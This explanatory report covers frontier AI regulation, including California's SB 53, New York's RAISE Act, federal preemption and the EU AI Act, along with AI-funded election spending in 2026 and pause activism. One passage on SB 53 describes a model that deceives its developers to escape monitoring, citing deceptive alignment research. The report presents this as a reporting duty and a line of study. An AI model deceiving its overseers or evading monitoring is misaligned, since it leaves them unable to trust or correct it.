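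Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as the sponsor closest to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had led the FTX Future Fund until it collapsed. A small group of people kept pursuing the idea after the first bill failed. Calvin, for example, had moved from the Action Fund to Encode.

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent Calvin a subpoena, served by a sheriff's deputy, for his private messages about SB 53, among other things. OpenAI said that Encode had supported Musk in the case and that it wanted to learn who funded the group. Calvin answered that Musk had nothing to do with Encode's work on the bill and accused OpenAI of intimidation.

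The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide when a model is dangerous, respond to the danger, use outside testers and protect model weights. They must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about whether they do. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a simpler report.

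In the law's findings, legislators noted that the leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily and concluded that reporting must become mandatory because not every company did it well. The companies' frameworks had followed ARC Evals' proposal. The law's central clause can therefore be traced unusually clearly to a document from the movement, though the idea reached legislators through companies that found the plans acceptable.

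However, SB 53 left out the most important part of the original idea. A responsible scaling policy committed a company to stop if its precautions fell short, and SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases. SB 53 bans only misleading statements and failure to follow the company's own plan, which the company may rewrite if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Supporters can reply that the state now punishes broken promises, which previously brought companies only embarrassment, but the law does little to restrain a company that promises little.

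Two other clauses resemble movement writing more closely than anything in SB 1047. One requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had described such "deceptive alignment" in a 2019 paper that they posted in parts on LessWrong. The other clause covers risks from models that a company uses internally before release, which Apollo Research examined in an April 2025 report. But the drafters may have taken either idea from the governor's experts or from the companies, whose own researchers had studied both.

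Industry pressure explains much of what SB 53 leaves out. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener dropped outside audits that would have begun in 2030 "to address opposition concerns". He also raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company above the new threshold. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

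### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started closer to SB 1047. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and industry-funded super PACs later spent heavily to defeat Bores. An early draft in the records of the New York State Senate borrows SB 1047's terms "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm". Both bills cover conduct by an AI that would, "if committed by a human, constitute a crime", and the wording that follows is almost identical. The draft's penalties of $10 million and then $30 million equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the minimum cost of a training run covered by SB 1047. Gounardes (2025) nevertheless defended the bill in everyday terms, comparing AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

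The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes her agreement with legislators to amend the law and align it with California's. The state Senate approved the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and Hochul signed them in March 2026.

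New York's drafters copied much of California's SB 53. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) even list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits, though wildfires are a more natural concern in California. Legislators kept some of their own bill, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. New York's law also requires more detail in the published plan. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

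New York also has a stronger supervisor. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs, much as the department charges banks and insurers. Large developers must also disclose their main owners. These provisions come from financial regulation, not from the movements.

The table compares the texts. The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 differed from the early draft but kept the same penalties.

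| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE, early 2025 draft | RAISE, final text, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100m to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100m to train | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with full duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue over $500m | Those that have spent over $100m on training frontier models | Those with annual revenue over $500m |
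| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500m of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1bn of damage | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
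| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every version measures a model by the computing power used to build it. A company that finds a more efficient method could build a dangerous model below the threshold, so California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by January 2027.

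Gounardes has since tried to restore some of the missing substance with a bill, introduced in May 2026, that would let New York's new office set minimum standards for companies' plans, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The last action listed there is the bill's referral to committee.

### The fight over preemption

SB 53 itself preempts some local law by stopping Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

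The proposal for a federal pause on state AI laws came from free-market policy circles. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, the think tank that published the coalition letter against SB 1047, proposed that Congress create a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025. In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote.

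In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a moratorium. Republican governors objected that it would override their states' laws, and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. Children's safety groups feared losing protections for minors, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

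Groups with effective altruist donors lobbied against the moratorium, but they did not produce that margin alone. Most of the laws at risk concerned children, discrimination, fake images or consumer protection, and their defenders rarely mentioned extinction. The groups contributed staff and arguments to the coalition, but the governors and Blackburn mattered more because they could move Republican votes.

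Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Republican leaders left preemption out in December, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial". According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led one side of a $150 million lobbying fight, with money from donors close to effective altruism. ARI backed state laws because it expected states to act much faster than Congress.

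On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. The order also required the White House science office to recommend legislation (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Its main advocate was David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The order could not by itself repeal a state law.

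The main drafters of preemption were a think tank scholar, congressional Republicans and an investor working in the White House. E/acc again played a small part, since investors and large companies had their own commercial reasons to want one light national rule. Federal lobbying reports do not measure e/acc's contribution, because they list the issues a firm lobbied on and the chambers it contacted but not the side it took.

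By June 2026 supporters of preemption were offering federal rules in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have set federal rules for frontier models and stopped states from regulating the development of AI for three years. The same few weeks brought a White House order on AI security and the passage of a frontier bill in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Industry and labour groups also objected, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports.

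In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the sections on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. It would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, pass independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. They had also narrowed the preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, co-sponsored the bill. Many of the Californian Democrats had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of the states, so his support is less of a reversal than it looks.

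The bill would give safety groups the outside audits they lost in both states, but it would take away some state powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the audits and safety frameworks as progress, but objects to the preemption of state law and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. A strong federal audit would protect people in every state, but if Congress later weakened the law, states might have no power to make up for it with their own laws.

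At the end of November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A separate Senate bill had followed a public resignation in September. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January. EPIC, a privacy group outside all four movements, had contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since the December order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

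The main court case concerns Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats as the test case. The state's original statute dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, an issue that worries AI ethics researchers more than effective altruists. Preemption therefore threatens both groups' laws, which gives them a reason to cooperate despite their quarrels.

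### The European Union's AI Act

The Future of Life Institute began lobbying in Brussels before any of the American bills existed. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated systems according to their use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring. It had no clear place for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The institute urged legislators to cover these models directly, so that their developers would share responsibility with the businesses that used them.

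In April 2023 a group of researchers that included Timnit Gebru also argued that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. The release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had probably done more than either group to convince politicians. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the underlying models. The French start-up Mistral lobbied hard against them, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In December negotiators reached a compromise that kept the rules but applied the strictest ones only to models with "systemic risk".

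The final law presumes such a risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The institute can fairly claim to have raised the subject early, but no clause is clearly its wording. The link to safety plans is stronger in the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law. Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote it after consulting companies and civil society. Under its safety chapter, companies write a framework that sets out when a risk becomes unacceptable and what they will do about it. Meta refused to sign the code.

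The code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. The duties on general-purpose models began that August as planned, although the Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026. Fines can then reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a longer delay for the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, with some postponed until August 2028. It did not propose changing the start date for the general-purpose rules.

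## Election spending in 2026

Effective altruists made their first serious attempt to elect one of their own in 2022. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET, ran for a new House seat in Oregon. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, another of the movement's priorities. Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent over $10 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, and the outside money became one of the main issues in the race. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about twice as many votes as Flynn.

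The donors of 2026 followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge sum, attacked a few opponents and supported likely allies in both parties (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit. The method depends on fear, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar against it.

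### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light AI regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network passes most of its money to other super PACs. Federal filings show that by early November it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which backs Republicans (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

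Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, who also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, which told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The nonprofit has sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, its Republican counterpart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

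Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because a donor that pays for a group's research and lobbying frees it to spend other donations on campaigns. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, at least $5.5 million had passed through Public First Action to super PACs without the original donors' names, even though the group's main demand of AI companies is transparency. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI.

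Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates who had the industry's support. Guardrails Alliance raised money from AI company employees and from two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage classifies both groups as "AI Populists".

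Public First is the closest to a movement organization. It shares the AI safety movement's demand for binding rules on frontier AI, and its allies include Dream NYC, a committee funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. But its largest known donor sells AI and would be subject to those rules. Industry donors fund Leading the Future. It argues, as accelerationist writers have, that regulation protects big companies and helps China, but none of its reported donors comes from e/acc's original circle of writers. The populist groups grew out of unions and Democratic campaigns. Gage lists no committee run by pause activists.

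### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also used opposite messages about Trump in Texas to support the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

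A candidate's win after such a campaign does not show that voters were persuaded about regulation, and voters could not easily tell what the sponsor wanted. The recipients of the money are also hard to trace. According to Birnbaum (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission had routed more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. The fake accounts tied to Leading the Future are a separate disclosure problem.

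### The primaries

In March, Leading the Future's candidates won Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Among them was Gober, who was backed by $750,000 in advertising. By the time of CNBC's count, 25 of the group's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races.

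These records are less impressive than they look. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a "back the winners" tactic, in which a committee spreads small sums across races its candidates will win anyway, to reward allies and improve its record. In the 2026 elections, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future followed the same pattern by supporting candidates in safe seats.

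Both networks took a real risk in only one primary, for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was one of several Democrats running there. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him to warn other legislators against sponsoring similar bills. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Including other committees, his supporters spent nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), so AI money in the primary reached about $27 million.

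Bores finished a close second in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator whom neither network had backed. On election night Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Fortune (2026), which reported the speech, found that AI money had brought little return across 35 elections.

If Leading the Future wanted a friendlier member of Congress, it got little for its money. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores does not. In a post quoted in an article on Encode's site, Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan and was about to take a senior role at OpenAI, wrote that it was not crazy to argue the network should have supported Bores. The attack may still have frightened other politicians, but a sponsor of a safety bill could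 also conclude that $8 million of attacks would bring in twice as much help.

### The general election

After New York, the two networks mostly avoided close contests. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

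Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A spokesman for Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor, said Conway regretted contributing. The only candidate the network had attacked heavily was a Democrat, which made it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan.

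The table lists the races that are most informative about the networks. The sums come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Gage, Stan and White, 2026). Accounts of the money behind Darline Graham vary because they cover different committees and dates.

| Race | What the AI committees did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network spent between $3.2m and $4.8m for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost to Annie Andrews |
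| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future spent $0.6m for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future spent $0.5m for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance later spent $0.6m against her | Lost to Don Davis |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First backed Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
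| Colorado 8th district | Public First spent $0.6m against Gabe Evans (Republican); an ally, You Can Push Back, had spent $1m for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| California 11th district | Public First gave at least $3m to a committee for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First spent $1m for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Lost to Shomari Figures |
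| Nebraska, Senate | Public First spent $0.3m for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Ohio, Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed Jon Husted (Republican) | Lost to Sherrod Brown |
| California 34th district | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez (Democrat), whom Leading the Future had backed | Lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres |

Gage counts South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina as Leading the Future's three competitive general-election races, and its candidates lost all three. This count slightly understates the network's losses because it leaves out Gomez and Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican, who also lost. Curi (2026) notes in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the network had backed both. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that promotes AI, spent smaller sums on Republicans in the Senate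 races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost.

The Democrats Public First backed won, including Rutinel, Wiener, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Four of its Republicans lost, and only Ricketts won. Wiener was running for a safe Democratic seat and had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for a decade, so it is unclear how much he needed the help.

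Both populist groups won all their contests: Tomorrow Together won six and Guardrails Alliance won five. Both opposed Husted, so the usual figure of 11 defeated targets includes him twice and amounts to ten people.

### Data centres on the ballot

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They voted against the industry on 40 of them, siding with it only in Harwood, North Dakota (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

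About half of the data centre measures were in Ohio. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Piqua, Urbana and three others approved outright bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Florida, Edgewater wrote a ban into its city charter. Some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory.

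The measures are the industry's clearest defeat. None of the four movements can take much credit for them, because the local complaints behind them had little to do with whether AI might escape human control. Polls are a better guide to national opinion than the 40 results, because opponents tend to force such votes where they are already strong. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own area. A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of respondents in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building more.

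### Reconciling the totals

The published totals for AI money range from $72.3 million to more than $180 million because they count different things.

The lower figure, which Gage uses, covers independent expenditures in federal races up to 6 November. It comes from a database of election commission filings for selected committees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Leading the Future and its allies account for $27.9 million, and the safety and populist committees for $44.4 million. White's tracker has a slightly higher total, $79 million across 68 seats. Her headline figure of $250 million also includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

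The higher figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), published on 29 September. This figure is the total that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits, so it includes money the groups had not spent and gifts to nonprofits that pay for lobbying, staff and general advertising. Leading the Future alone ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

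Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July, Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed counted $75.8 million in the group's three main committees. The announced total may include pledges and gifts to Build American AI.

The industry side raised more for its super PACs, and as late as July, Axios described the safety groups as far behind in fundraising. The safety groups still spent more on candidates, but nearly $19 million of the $44.4 million went to Bores, and the two sides' spending would have been much closer without that race.

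Neither total includes spending on state elections. Committees funded by Meta were ready to spend $65 million on candidates for state office, and Meta and Google set up another committee with $10 million for California legislative races.

Committees must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but they disclose their donors later. Building the Future, a new committee in the Leading the Future network, had spent $400,000 on Graham before it reported any donations. Super PACs did not have to report donations they received between mid-October and 23 November until 3 December, a month after the vote. Donations made in the last weeks of the campaign could therefore affect the donor totals, though they would hardly change the spending figures.

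### What the money did

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and seven Senate seats. NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). In such a year, a committee could do well simply by backing Democrats.

Public First used money from the same donors to support candidates from both parties, so its record is close to a natural experiment. Its candidates' results divided along party lines, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than its spending. Public First may have picked stronger Democrats than Republicans, which would weaken this comparison. But in Florida's 25th district, the only race where a Republican it backed faced a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, the Democrat won.

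The same caution applies to the populists, because nine of their ten targets were Republicans. The tenth, Gomez, lost to another Democrat, a democratic socialist, so the swing between the parties cannot explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance's campaign may have contributed, but one race is weak evidence, and the group spread $1.2 million across its attacks on Gomez and two other candidates.

By early September, campaigns and outside groups from both parties had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a finding that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him despite $64 million of cryptocurrency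 money. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) shows that public opinion had turned against data centres before most of this money was spent.

In an NBC exit poll, which Gage cites from Politico, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure combines two subjects that voters may see differently, and people can care about an issue without changing their vote. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. In July, Axios's *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had similarly found that candidates were not yet winning or losing on AI alone.

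Spending can also change how legislators behave without changing election results, but Leading the Future seems to have failed at this too. After punishing the sponsor of one safety law, it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. After the New York primary it declared its support for "strong and smart guardrails", wording that a safety group could have used. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future says it will return in 2028, and legislators who remember the attack on Bores may take that seriously.

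Public First has gained more definite access. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will take the seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up. Pelosi opposed SB 1047. From January, Wiener can vote on whether a federal law should override SB 53.

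## Protests, open letters and meetings with legislators

Pause activists, who had no super PAC in 2026, tried to persuade legislators by showing them that voters cared. PauseAI hopes to supply the public support that Saskia Bricmont told its organisers she needed. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that leaders judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, even a badly written letter helps, because it shows that a voter took the trouble to write.

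### From a chat server to a legislator's office

PauseAI began as a Discord server with a weekly group call. Members who wanted to do more started groups in their own countries, where they handed out leaflets or wrote to politicians. Most had never campaigned before. In Germany, when the organisers find someone who might lead a group in a new city, an experienced volunteer travels there to help advertise and run the first event. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national organisers make sure it can survive if its leader moves away.

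PauseAI volunteers learn to organise and lobby at conferences called PauseCon. The first, in London in June 2025, trained about 60 people. About 80 people from 15 countries attended another in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium. About 200 people a month now apply to volunteer with PauseAI's national groups, and the French group has over a hundred paying members and its own staff. Far fewer people volunteer regularly. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, estimated in 2026 that about 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 would reliably turn up when asked.

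Maxime Fournes now runs PauseAI's international organisation, and its founder, Joep Meindertsma, sits on the board. National groups choose their own activities but must accept a common charter, a set of agreed messages and a code of conduct. The central office can stop a group that breaks them from using the PauseAI name. PauseAI's leaders fear that a fast-growing movement could turn against technology in general.

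PauseAI also gives supporters a tool called Activoice, which sends a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. In its first international campaign, timed for India's AI summit in February 2026, twelve national groups sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Such emails are evidence of how many people support a campaign but not of strong commitment, because sending one takes so little effort.

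Meetings have produced more specific results. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference in February 2026. One of them, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, suggested extending the code of practice so that it could restrict AI development beyond certain capability levels. PauseAI's German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its call for "red lines" on AI.

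In Britain, PauseAI UK proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025. It sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment that the group had written for a cybersecurity bill, though an amendment from a single backbencher rarely becomes law without government support. When PauseAI UK showed a documentary about California's SB 1047 in Parliament, two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff came.

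PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026 and scheduled meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 volunteers. The volunteers asked each office to support a treaty halting frontier AI development and to publicly acknowledge the risk of extinction. As a fallback, they asked offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal on federal testing of advanced AI. A MIRI employee who took part found the aides' questions encouraging but hard to interpret, since an aide's job is to make visitors feel heard. The employee's representatives were all Democrats, who will not control committees until January.

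ControlAI has won more public support from legislators. Its small British team briefed parliamentarians one at a time and asked them to back a short statement that acknowledged the extinction warnings and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By the end of 2025, more than 100 members of the British parliaments and assemblies had signed. They came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The statement asked for less than PauseAI does, since a signatory could support regulation without supporting a pause. It also did not oblige ministers to act. PauseAI (2026) complained in February that the government had not produced new legislation on AI safety or even begun a consultation.

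### Open letters

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which gave PauseAI its name, called on governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not pause for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The early list also contained false names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who denied signing.

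Musk himself started an AI company, xAI, that year. The letter had more effect on politicians than on companies. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act, including Benifei, cited the letter and asked world leaders to hold a summit on powerful AI. Britain held one at Bletchley Park that November, though ChatGPT's sudden success had already made the subject urgent. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an activist group, advertised a PauseAI protest at Bletchley Park and a London campaign by ControlAI. It also publicised a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than people.

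The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the pause letter, but in May 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no specific requests of its signatories.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand in its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, another signatory, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the risk need not fall to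 zero, but must be far lower than it is. The list of signatories shows that people on the left and right can agree on the goal, but signing does not oblige anyone to vote for a ban, and no government has adopted one.

The open letter most likely to have changed a company's conduct was narrower than the others. In August 2025, 63 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Time magazine established that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

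Google may have planned this anyway, and the embarrassment of the Time article may have mattered more than the signatures. But the letter had advantages over the two famous ones, because it asked one company to keep a promise it had already made, and anyone could later check whether it had. It also gave PauseAI UK useful contacts among the signatories, several of whom spoke in the December debate.

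### The marches

Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two participants, Miller and the organiser, Alistair Stewart. That October, the international group planned events in seven places in six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*. In June 2025, about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office.

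On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's present harms, marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause. The march brought together the rival camps of AI safety and AI ethics. Da Rui and Fournes, who were among the organisers, report that people who had come because of present harms also ended up favouring a pause at the closing discussion.

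The American marches make a more precise demand. Stop the AI Race, organised by Michaël Trazzi, who made the documentary about SB 1047, wants each major company's chief executive to promise to pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. A company can make this promise without risking its lead. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a general protest against AI. The difficulty is establishing whether a pause is credible, since somebody would have to check the laboratories, including those in China.

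*AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reports that the March 2026 demonstration went from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, and that none of the companies responded publicly. Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle, but Trazzi does not accept such remarks as a commitment. Trazzi quotes Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants come from the AI safety community and half from groups like those that oppose data centres.

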